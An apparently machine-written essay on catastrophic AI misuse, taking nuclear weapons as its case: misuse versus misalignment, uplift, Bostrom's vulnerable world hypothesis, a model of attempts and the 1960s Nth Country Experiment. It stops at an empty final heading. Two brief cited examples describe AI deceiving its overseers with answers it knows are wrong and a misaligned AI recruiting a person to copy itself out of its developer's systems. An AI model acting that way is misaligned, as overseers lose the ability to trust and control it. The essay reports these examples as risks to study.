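# How capable AI in the hands of malicious or incompetent people could lead to catastrophe, including AI-assisted nuclear weapons

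## What the danger is and the terms needed to discuss it

AI misuse is harm that a person causes by directing an artificial intelligence (AI) towards it. The AI need not malfunction or have aims of its own. In the simplest case, someone who wants to kill many people asks a capable AI for help, and that help allows an attack to succeed that would otherwise have failed.

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. As they get better at science and engineering, they become more like an expert adviser available to anyone. The worry is that they could help a weak actor cause mass destruction. A weak actor here is an individual, small group or poorly resourced state that could not do this with its own skills and means. Nuclear weapons are a hard case because a bomb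 takes rare material and industrial plant as well as knowledge. If AI could bring one within a weak actor's reach, most other weapons would be within reach too. Even if AI could not do this, it would be useful to know exactly which obstacle prevented it.

### Faithful to whom?

Many of the best-known warnings about AI concern a different danger, misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The usual fear is that such an AI, once more capable than people, would gain power at their expense, because power helps with almost any aim. Researchers hope to prevent this through alignment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) gives the common first approximation that an AI is aligned if it "tries to do what its designers/users want it to do".

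The definition joins designers and users with a slash, but the two may want different things, and one user may want what another fears. An AI that faithfully serves its users will work towards bad outcomes if they have "thoughtless or even malicious goals", as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put it. They add that large-scale misuse depends on a fair degree of alignment, since nobody can carry out a plan with a system that doesn't reliably follow it. Reducing misalignment can therefore make misuse easier. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly do so, though they see no reason in principle why every technique must.

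Their argument is about an AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work and could dominate humanity, and the misuser they mostly have in mind is someone who controls that AI and wants to rule. A weak actor seeking a single weapon could use a much less capable AI. It would only have to be competent, meaning that it reliably carries out the task it is given, whether the task is good or bad, and capable enough to make one project succeed that would otherwise fail.

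An obvious reply is to make the AI faithful to its developer, who can train it to refuse the wrong users. Google DeepMind, a leading AI company, takes this approach in its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which defines both misuse and misalignment by what the developer intends. Misuse occurs when a user intentionally instructs the AI to cause harm "against the intent of the developer", such as when a hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the AI itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for instance by giving its overseers persuasive answers that it knows are wrong. Under these definitions, an AI that refuses to help the hacker is behaving as an aligned system should.

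Training an AI to refuse harmful requests helps a good deal, so long as the developer means well and keeps control of the system. It does not stop a developer with bad intentions, and it does little to stop a thief who copies the model and removes that training. Even a well-meaning AI with an honest developer cannot verify why a user wants something, and much of the knowledge behind weapons also has peaceful uses. Besides refusal, Shah and colleagues propose monitoring, limits on who may use dangerous capabilities, and security against theft. They also warn that misuse and misalignment can combine. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the company's computers.

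### Malicious and incompetent users

A malicious user intends to cause harm, as when a member of a doomsday sect asks an AI to plan the destruction of a city. An incompetent user causes harm unintentionally, through error or carelessness. For example, an officer at a missile-warning station might set up an AI to report any possible launch directly to commanders, without realizing how many false alarms this will produce. Even if the AI follows the instruction correctly, one of those false alarms could start a war during a crisis.

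Malice and incompetence call for different precautions. Threats of punishment, background checks and refusals work against bad intent, which the officer doesn't have. He would pass any check and would probably be grateful for a warning. But he holds a position that a sect member is unlikely to reach, and it gives him so much power that an ordinary mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Published definitions do not agree on where he belongs. For Shah and colleagues misuse has to be intentional, while a "mistake" is harm that the AI causes without realizing it, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line that it did not know needed repair. The officer's case is not quite either of these, and they say themselves that their categories are not exhaustive. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, draws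 a wider line: misuse covers any catastrophe whose main cause is human decisions about how to use AI, as opposed to an AI acting against its operators. The officer falls inside it. The wider line is more useful here, because with both kinds of user a human supplies the aim and the AI carries it out. (Martin's name for the opposite category, "accident" risks, invites confusion. It refers to events such as a takeover by a misaligned AI, and leaves out accidents of the officer's kind.)

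### The least one needs to know about nuclear weapons

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium can't be used in a bomb without enrichment, and plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Anyone who wants a bomb must therefore produce the material, which has taken states large industrial plants, or get it from someone who already has it. An AI can explain the physics, but a person with that explanation would still need the material.

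Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in the world in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. There is no credible public evidence that any non-state group has ever had a nuclear weapon. Proliferation is the spread of these weapons, or of the ability to make them, to new holders. A weak state that built a bomb would join nine others, but a terrorist group would be the first to have one, so there is no past success from which to estimate its chances.

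### Uplift

That an AI will answer a question about weapons tells us little about how dangerous it is. The answer may be in any library. What matters is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with AI, compared with the best help available without it:

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success with the best help available without AI)

A group might have a 2% chance of success with textbooks, search engines and whatever experts it could hire, and a 5% chance if it also had an AI. The AI's uplift would then be three percentage points. (These figures, like those below, are invented for illustration.) Comparing the AI-assisted group with one working from memory would make the AI look more dangerous than it is. An alarming answer may give no uplift if it only repeats a public textbook. Finding the error in a failed experiment may give a lot, even if the answer looks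 dull.

Uplift on one part of a task is also different from uplift on the whole. Suppose a bomb project needs both the right knowledge and enough fissile material. Without AI, the group has a 1 in 10 chance of mastering the knowledge and, if it does, a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the material, so its overall chance is 1 in 100,000. If AI raises the first figure to 9 in 10 and leaves the second unchanged, the overall chance becomes 9 in 100,000. AI has then made success nine times as likely, but has added less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the chance. A reader who sees only one of these descriptions will get the wrong impression. If AI also made getting the material ten times as likely, the overall chance would rise to 90 in 100,000, so the danger depends heavily on whether AI helps with the hardest step.

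The danger also depends on who receives the help. A good AI may let novices do what experts could already do, which increases the number of people able to cause a known kind of harm, or let experts do what nobody could do before, which increases the worst possible harm. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile from 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice on global problems, considers both cases in biology. It cites a test of practical virology on which several AI systems outscored human virologists, as a sign that they could assist novices, and it treats specialized design tools as a danger mainly in the hands of sophisticated actors. With nuclear weapons, helping a novice would mean helping someone repeat what the United States first did in 1945, while helping an expert would mean helping to develop new kinds of weapon. Martin ranks "advanced nuclear arms" behind biological weapons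 and cyberattacks among the long-term risks of AI, but gives as the example pure fusion weapons, which would be a new kind. We therefore can't infer from this ranking whether AI could help a weak actor build a crude bomb of an old type.

### How large a catastrophe

The word "catastrophe" covers events of very different sizes. A mass-casualty event kills thousands or even millions of people but leaves the rest of the world functioning. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed tens of thousands, but Hiroshima is a large city today. Civilizational devastation would wreck governments, trade and food supplies across much of the world and might kill billions, but the survivors could in time recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if it killed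 few people, because the loss would be permanent.

Writers on AI risk do not always say which level they mean. Shah and colleagues aim to prevent "severe harm", defined as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", which could describe any of the three levels. Martin is stricter and scores each scenario separately on how likely it is to happen and how likely it would then be to end in existential catastrophe. This distinction matters for nuclear weapons because one crude bomb in one city would cause mass casualties without necessarily threatening humanity. For that, something more would have to follow, such as a retaliatory strike on a country that had nothing to do with the attack. Evidence that AI could help a terrorist get a bomb is therefore not enough to show that AI misuse could end civilization.

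### From Bill Joy to the present

The fear that knowledge could let private individuals cause mass destruction predates today's AI systems. Its best-known early statement is *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics differed from the weapons of the twentieth century because they needed neither large facilities nor rare raw materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

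Joy put nuclear weapons in a different category because building them had required, "at least for a time", closely guarded information and raw materials that were "effectively unavailable". He also feared engineered organisms because they can multiply, whereas a bomb goes off only once. So the essay gives less support to worries about a homemade nuclear bomb than its fame might suggest. It is more useful on the gap between wanting to cause great harm and being able to. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people in a 17-year campaign of letter bombs and other devices, and Joy remarked that we were lucky he was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. An AI that could supply the missing knowledge of biology would remove that protection. Joy did not make this argument himself, and intelligent machines figure in his essay mainly as possible successors to humanity.

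Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar point as a joke. In a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", in which the "minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" falls by a point every year and a half. The name refers to the observation that computing power grows exponentially. Yudkowsky was arguing specifically that faster computers let people with less understanding build a powerful AI, without making it any easier to build a safe one. His mad scientist is more like the incompetent user than the terrorist, and causes a catastrophe by building a misaligned AI. No measurements support the joke as a general law of technology, and it fits nuclear weapons badly, since only nine states have them more than eighty years after the first test.

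Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an easily made weapon and Dario Amodei's argument about AI and destructive ability have since developed the worry further. Recent surveys of the subject treat misuse as a field of its own. Martin started from a 2019 survey of AI risk researchers, whose median answers put around 40% of the probability of an AI catastrophe on war, misuse and "other" scenarios, outside the familiar scenarios of AI takeover. Their median confidence in their own estimates was only 2 out of 7. Martin judges war to be the largest danger overall, but thinks one scenario of mass terror may be comparable, in which AI irreversibly spreads the means of making weapons of mass destruction to millions of people. Martin says the scores behind these judgements come from intuition.

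Martin also gives two conditions for misuse to be the main danger. AI would have to advance gradually enough that human organizations using it remain the chief actors for years, and the systems would have to be aligned, or at least obedient, enough that misalignment does not overshadow other dangers. If either condition fails, weak actors with capable AI assistants may never become the main problem.

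80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey of 1,345 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. About 73% expressed substantial or extreme concern that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Grace and colleagues could not tell whether respondents were concerned because they thought the outcome likely or because they thought it would be terrible, so the result is limited evidence of how likely it is. 80,000 Hours thinks rogue states and terrorists are less likely than large companies and major governments to have AI capable of creating new weapons of mass destruction, unless they steal a model, get past its safeguards, or use one that its developer has published for anyone to download and run.

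## Why giving more people the ability to destroy raises the risk

The worry about weak actors is that, although almost everyone would refuse to destroy a city, somebody eventually would if enough people could. The danger depends on how many people have the ability, how many of them would use it, and what other obstacles they face.

### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this reasoning its best-known form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who read in the newspaper on 12 September 1933 that Lord Rutherford, a leading authority on the atom, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, and while walking he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind both reactors and bombs. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of fissile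 material. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

In this imaginary history, Szilard sees at once that nobody else must find out. He can ask other physicists to stop publishing on the subject, as the real Szilard did, but few will listen unless he explains why, and explaining would let more people know the secret. Even perfect secrecy would only delay the discovery's spread, because general progress in physics would soon allow any inventive science student to make it independently.

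In the imaginary version, as in real life, Szilard goes to Einstein and they write to President Roosevelt. The real letter helped to start the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. After the imaginary letter, the government might try to ban nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories. It could not explain the ban to the public without revealing the secret. It would have to close university physics departments, which would leave many physicists with time to wonder what was so dangerous. Some would work it out, and a few of those would tell their colleagues to impress them, or publish because they disapproved of the ban. Government employees would reveal details by accident, spies would carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists would make the discovery themselves.

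Once the secret is out, governments can only try to take away the ingredients. No civilization can do without metal, but a government could ban glass and seize batteries, and after the loss of a few cities it would have public support for trying. Even so, broken glass would remain for years and some people would hide their batteries. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists, people seeking revenge and the merely curious would go on destroying cities. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and the police may execute on the spot anyone who has forbidden materials. In the pessimistic ending, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more. The survivors still remember the method, so the danger returns when they relearn how to make glass and electricity.

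The story separates two explanations for our survival since 1945, control and luck. Treaties and policing have helped keep nuclear weapons in few hands, but they have only had to control a rare material that is hard to make. They would have failed if the bomb had been easy to make, and Bostrom considers it luck that it was not.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, and nuclear weapons were a grey one. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and inventions can't be undone. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default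 condition".

That phrase refers to three features of the present world. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance and cannot reliably solve problems that need all states to cooperate, particularly when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

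Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Today, 15% of the population is more than 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15% or less. The threshold is well short of an existential catastrophe, for which Bostrom defines a separate version of the hypothesis. He does not try to prove either version and regards the question as open, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that the hypothesis is false.

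Of the kinds of vulnerability Bostrom describes, Type-1 is the one that concerns weak actors. It exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The easier the technology is to use, the less destructive it needs to be, and vice versa. If anyone could build a hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would be vulnerable even though no single bomb could devastate civilization, because hundreds of people acting separately would each destroy a city.

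If a bomb instead took five semi-skilled people a year to make, and was bulky with a yield of only a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks it might not count as a Type-1 vulnerability. Most cities would probably survive, although a well-funded terrorist group would be much more dangerous than it is today. But if the same five people could spend that year making a germ that can kill billions from a single release, one success would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and he thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

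An AI that brought a crude nuclear bomb within reach of a dedicated team would gravely endanger cities, but by Bostrom's reckoning it might not endanger civilization. For the number of attacks alone to do that, the AI would have to bring bombs within reach of hundreds of separate attackers.

### When ability and motive meet

Bostrom's argument applies to any technology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that AI could bring about something like the situation Bostrom describes. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he begins by supposing that AIs reliably do what people want and that anyone can rent one with the abilities of a genius. He takes up Joy's fear of knowledge-enabled mass destruction and points out that killing on a large scale requires both motive and ability, which the same person has rarely had.

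Amodei suggests that ability and motive may even tend to exclude each other. Someone who could release a plague probably has a lot to lose, including a doctorate in molecular biology and a promising career, and is probably disciplined. Someone who wants to kill many strangers is more likely to be a disturbed loner who could never get through the training. Amodei lists some exceptions: Kaczynski, the Unabomber; Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks; and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that killed 14 people with sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability.

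A capable AI could give a loner a specialist's skill. Amodei worries less about it reciting facts than about it guiding a person of average ability through a long and delicate process. It could work out what went wrong after each failure, much as technical support helps a customer repair a computer, but over weeks or months. Biology is "by far" the area that worries him most, because a disease could kill so many people and is so hard to defend against. He mentions nuclear technology only in a short list of other fields to which he thinks much of the argument applies.

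This argument applies less well to nuclear weapons. Amodei notes that the materials for biological weapons have become much easier to get, so expertise is now the main thing a would-be attacker lacks. Someone who wants a nuclear bomb also lacks fissile material, which an AI cannot supply.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict Amodei's claim about ability and motive. He answers that we should expect this while attacks are difficult. If only capable people succeed, the attackers we know about will be capable, whatever the others are like. School shootings take little skill, and the people who commit them are not an educated elite. His answer is logically sound, but it means that we can't use records of successful attackers to confirm his claim either. For that, we would need to know how many people wanted to commit mass murder but gave up because it was too hard,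 and such people are very difficult to count.

### A model of attempts

A short calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that a certain number of people know enough to make a serious attempt at mass destruction, that a fixed share of them try each year, and that every attempt has the same chance of success. Then:

successes per year = people able × share who try each year × chance of success

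If the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in T years is:

risk = 1 − exp(−successes per year × T)

The numbers in the table are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

| Situation | People able | Share who try each year | Chance of success | Successes per year | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only experts have the knowledge | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 0.0001 | 0.5% |
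| AI spreads the knowledge | 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1 | practically 100% |
| AI spreads it, but the motive is rarer | 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 39% |
| AI spreads it, but a material is very scarce | 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.00001 | 0.05% |
| AI spreads it, and the material is less scarce | 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 39% |

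Suppose a thousand experts know how to cause a catastrophe, and on average one of them tries every thousand years and one succeeds every ten thousand. If AI gives the same knowledge to ten million people, there will be an average of ten attempts and one success every year. The risk rises because more people are able to try, even though each person is no more likely to do so.

If success also requires a material that people obtain in only one attempt in a million, those ten attempts a year add up to a risk of 0.05% over fifty years. That is a tenth of the risk from the thousand experts who faced no such shortage. AI has still multiplied the risk by ten thousand in this case, but the risk remains small. The size of the risk therefore depends on whether AI can supply whatever limits success. If it cannot, most of the additional attempts fail, but the limit must be very strict to keep the risk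 low. With ten attempts a year, the fifty-year risk stays below 1% only if no more than about one attempt in 50,000 succeeds.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, estimated how long a civilization can last once many of its members are able to end it. The estimate depends on two quantities: E, the number of people or groups who control a means of ending civilization, and P, the chance that each of them will use it in a given year. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is roughly 0.7/(E × P). If a million people each have a one-in-a-billion chance of acting in a given year, the median survival time is about 700 years. If ten thousand people each have a one-in-ten-million chance, the probability that civilization ends within ten years is about 1%.

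Sotos counted scientific authors to estimate how large E might become. Over eight years, more than 1.5 million people published articles on genetic techniques, and almost 180,000 of them published five or more. These people might one day be able to misuse a discovery, though Sotos grants that far fewer actually engineer organisms. For nuclear weapons he puts E at only about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Designs for the weapons are comparatively well known, but he counts only people who can also obtain the weapons and deliver enough of them.

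Both calculations assume independent attempts at a constant rate, which is certainly wrong in detail. Killers imitate one another, and a first success would probably inspire more attempts as well as a crackdown. If Amodei is right, the share of people who try would also rise as the ability spread beyond experts. Suppose one in ten million experts tries each year, compared with one in a million other people. If the group with the ability went from a thousand experts to ten million ordinary people, a 10,000-fold increase, the number of attempts would rise 100,000-fold. But the newcomers would presumably be less persistent and fail more often.

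We also do not know the rate, and using an average of the possible rates can overstate the risk. If we thought a rate of one success a year and a rate of practically zero were equally likely, the fifty-year risk would be about 50%. Putting the average of the two rates into the formula would wrongly give a near-certainty.

### Have individuals become more dangerous?

If technology keeps making individuals more destructive, the effect should appear in records of past killings. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a reply to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had not yet seen data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for one. Sandberg reported that an index of weapon lethality climbs steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but that a nuclear weapon is about as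 lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and that the heavier weapons need big support teams.

In *Myth of the Lone Villain*, a 2012 essay he has since updated, the technology writer Kevin Kelly proposes that a person working alone can kill no more people today than two thousand years ago. Weapons experts told him that one person could kill several hundred, which an arsonist or someone who sank a ship could always have done. Killing more, he argues, takes more people. Nineteen hijackers killed about 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, or at most about 150 each. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, roughly one for each death at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Kelly attributes this pattern to the many helpers that powerful weapons need, any of whom may object to what they are helping with.

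The security expert Bruce Schneier takes the opposite view in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*. He argues that a single attacker or small group can now cause "more destruction than ever before", citing more harmful guns, bigger explosions and nastier malicious software. His evidence is about what the tools can do, whereas Hanson wanted a count of what people have done with them.

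Existing counts of terrorist attacks give Schneier little support. *Is terrorism getting worse?* (2007) plotted 10,936 fatal attacks and found that the average number of deaths per attack rose by roughly one every twenty years. *Evolution of Global Terrorism* (LaFree and Dugan, 2018) found more attacks in 2014 than in any other year since its data began in 1970. But a major reason was the rise of Islamic State, which carried out five of the twenty deadliest attacks of the period. Islamic State governed territory and had an army, so we can learn hardly anything about individuals from its record.

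Hanson and Kelly, then, have the better case about the past, but it is less clear how much that should reassure us. A gradual trend in averages doesn't rule out a sudden jump. For example, a chart of deaths per bomb would have looked unremarkable until August 1945. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen makes a more general argument against relying on past safety. He asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap procedures that anyone could follow to cause a world-changing catastrophe. He argues that we can't rule them out just because nobody has stumbled on one, since chance explores only a minute fraction of the ways matter can be arranged, while a person who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous ones.

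To illustrate this, Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, since carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, but magnesium can burn in it. Once the inhabitants had learned enough chemistry, any of them could set the planet's surface alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark, though Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. They would have had no hint of the danger from thousands of years without a fire.

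This shows that we could be in great danger even though our past has been safe, but it gives no reason to think that we live on such a planet, and Nielsen does not claim that we do. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. He sees many possible positions between the two and doubts that anyone can test them in the usual sense. Someone who invented a cheap way to wipe us out would refute the friendly hypothesis, but would not have shown that the disaster was almost inevitable. We can still judge one hypothesis more plausible than the other, and Nielsen thinks that people do so largely by instincts that come from their training.

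For nuclear weapons, an unpleasant surprise would most likely be an easier way to produce fissile material. Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only around $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, so energy doesn't explain why bombs are expensive. Bostrom advises against research into ways of producing weapons-grade material with less energy or in smaller plants, because such methods would weaken one of the main barriers to proliferation. AI could add to the danger in a less familiar way by helping experts find such a method. Everyone who tried to build a bomb would then be more likely to succeed, which could matter more than teaching textbook physics to millions of people.

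### How rare is the wish to destroy?

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is one he has seldom heard, that the people who could use AI to commit mass murder might not do so. A disease may well infect the attacker. It is hard to aim at particular victims, and it has little appeal for a man who pictures himself in a gun battle. The work would take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience for it, even with an AI to guide them. (A nuclear bomb would suit a taste for spectacle better, but would demand more patience still.)

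Amodei nevertheless calls this "very flimsy protection". The kinds of murder people commit can change without any technical cause. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later. Terrorists with a cause can also be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September were. Amodei would bet against a biological attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But over a few years and millions of people, he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties that could reach the millions.

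Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would attempt mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He offers no survey or count in support. His figure is a number of people, while the model above uses a number of attempts per year. If ten million people had the ability, one in a million would be ten attackers, and most of them would be dead or in prison after a first attempt, so ten attempts every year for fifty years would require a steady supply of new attackers. Still, the motive would have to be extraordinarily rare for its rarity to protect us. If it were a hundred times rarer than in the main example, with one attempt every ten years, the fifty-year risk would still be 39% if one attempt in ten succeeded.

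An attacker does not have to want the end of civilization. In the "easy nukes" story, hundreds of people destroy one city each, for reasons that include revenge, extortion and delusion. Bostrom sees similar motives today among malicious hackers, some of whom have disabled city services for ransom, though he is sure that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon. Some of those who cause a catastrophe might mean no harm. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) calls this "agential error", and Sotos includes folly and ineptitude in P alongside hatred. The people who could cause a catastrophe therefore include incompetent users, who greatly outnumber would-be mass murderers.

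Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people who want destruction, would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because we have hardly any idea how many attackers a future technology would need to devastate civilization. It could be one or many thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed lies between the residual's new size and its old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if our uncertainty covers three to six orders of magnitude, the number needed falls in that range in 5 to 10% of cases.

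In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment on Bostrom's article, Ćirković objects that something made the people in the residual what they are, so the group is not fixed. He suggests that for a significant fraction of them it was totalitarianism. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He recommends working against totalitarian movements and deradicalizing the people they have shaped.

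A novel is weak evidence for a claim about real terrorists, but if the attempts model is right, a policy of this kind would be more useful in some circumstances than Bostrom allows. Halving the number of attempts halves the risk when a scarce material makes almost every attempt fail, but it makes no practical difference when one attempt succeeds every year, because one success every two years is still a disaster.

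### What AI gives the defenders

Kelly's explanation of why lone killers have stayed weak also implies that AI might make them stronger, because an obedient AI could do the work of helpers who might have refused. Kelly raised this possibility when he updated his essay, and answered that society can use the same AI to identify and block the attacker. His case is also stronger because it is easier for AI to replace helpers who do calculations than those who run an industrial plant, and because developers can train AI to refuse dangerous requests, as a human helper might.

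Still, attackers and defenders do not gain equally in every field. Amodei is fairly hopeful about computer security, where he thinks defenders who invest properly could keep pace. He is much less hopeful about biology, because germs spread by themselves, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organized quickly for large numbers of people. Sotos adds that every new kind of attack may need its own defence, and that a remedy, once invented, must still be manufactured, perhaps in billions of doses, and distributed before the disease takes hold.

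Bostrom remarks that there may be no technology that protects against a nuclear explosion, so defenders have to act before the weapon goes off. The difficulty of building a bomb helps them, because a project that takes years and needs a rare material gives police, intelligence services and inspectors many chances to notice it. AI can also help them search. If AI made attackers ten times as likely to complete a bomb, but also helped defenders stop nine out of ten who would otherwise have succeeded, the risk would stay the same. But defenders would have almost no time to notice a weapon that anyone could make in an afternoon.

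Bostrom sees no general solution to that extreme case except extremely effective preventive policing, with global governance to make sure every state takes part. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, an AI analyses the recordings in real time, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP.

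This part of the argument troubles Hanson most. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he fears the same is true of policies designed around very unlikely extremes, because one can imagine equally extreme disasters caused by too much government, such as a surveillance state that nobody could ever remove. Bostrom acknowledges that despots could abuse such a system, and says his paper does not settle whether it would be desirable overall. Nielsen takes the danger more seriously than Hanson, but he too recoils from a world in which "you now live under Big Brother". He wants researchers to find out whether they can design surveillance that stops catastrophes and provably protects people's liberties.

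## How far lack of knowledge has kept people from building nuclear weapons

AI supplies knowledge more directly than it supplies anything else. A capable AI would therefore remove the main obstacle for would-be bomb makers if they have mostly failed because they didn't know how to build a bomb, but it would help them less if they failed for other reasons. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory partly tested whether lack of knowledge was the main obstacle, using three young physicists.

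### The Nth Country Experiment

At the start of 1964, four states had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and France. American officials did not know how many others would follow, and called this the "Nth country problem". That spring the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, set out to learn whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could design one from unclassified sources (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019). Much of what we know about the answer comes from declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute, although government reviewers blacked out nearly all the technical content.

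The laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory told them to design an explosive with a "militarily significant" yield, a small number of which would give a small nation real influence in its foreign relations. They could use any public literature and the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid all classified information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because an experienced designer's facial expression might have told them whether they were on the right track.

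The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, more than two and a half years after they started. They had chosen the harder of the two bomb types used in 1945, partly because they found it more interesting. A real government might care more about quick results than interesting physics, according to a critique of the experiment. Selden told the journalist Oliver Burkeman, in *How two students built an A-bomb* (2003), that their plans were so detailed that "Joe's Machine Shop downtown" could have made the device. Dobson recalls in the same article that after their last presentation at Livermore, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

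Nobody built the bomb, so the evidence that it would have worked is the judgement of experts who had built other bombs. Their judgement is good evidence about the design, but the experiment left out most of the work of a real project. Dobson and Selden assumed that their imaginary country had plutonium, along with explosives plants, workshops and test facilities. The report estimated that the plants to produce the plutonium would cost $60 million (roughly $600 million today) and need several hundred staff. Selden told Burkeman that obtaining the fissile material is the major problem and "drives the whole project".

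They also had help beyond public sources. When they wanted to know how a part of the design would behave, they wrote a description of a test and sent it to the laboratory. The laboratory returned the results some days later, and they never learned whether someone had carried out the test or only calculated the answer. Three people working alone would have had to do the tests or calculations themselves.

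The title of the article that brought the experiment to wide attention, Stober's *No Experience Necessary* (2003), is accurate, but the work certainly required ability. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they could not. The laboratory selected its physicists strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. The experiment therefore shows that by the 1960s a country with a few very good physicists did not need secret information to design a bomb, but not how people without such physicists would have fared. An AI would change the position of those people most.

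### A student's term paper

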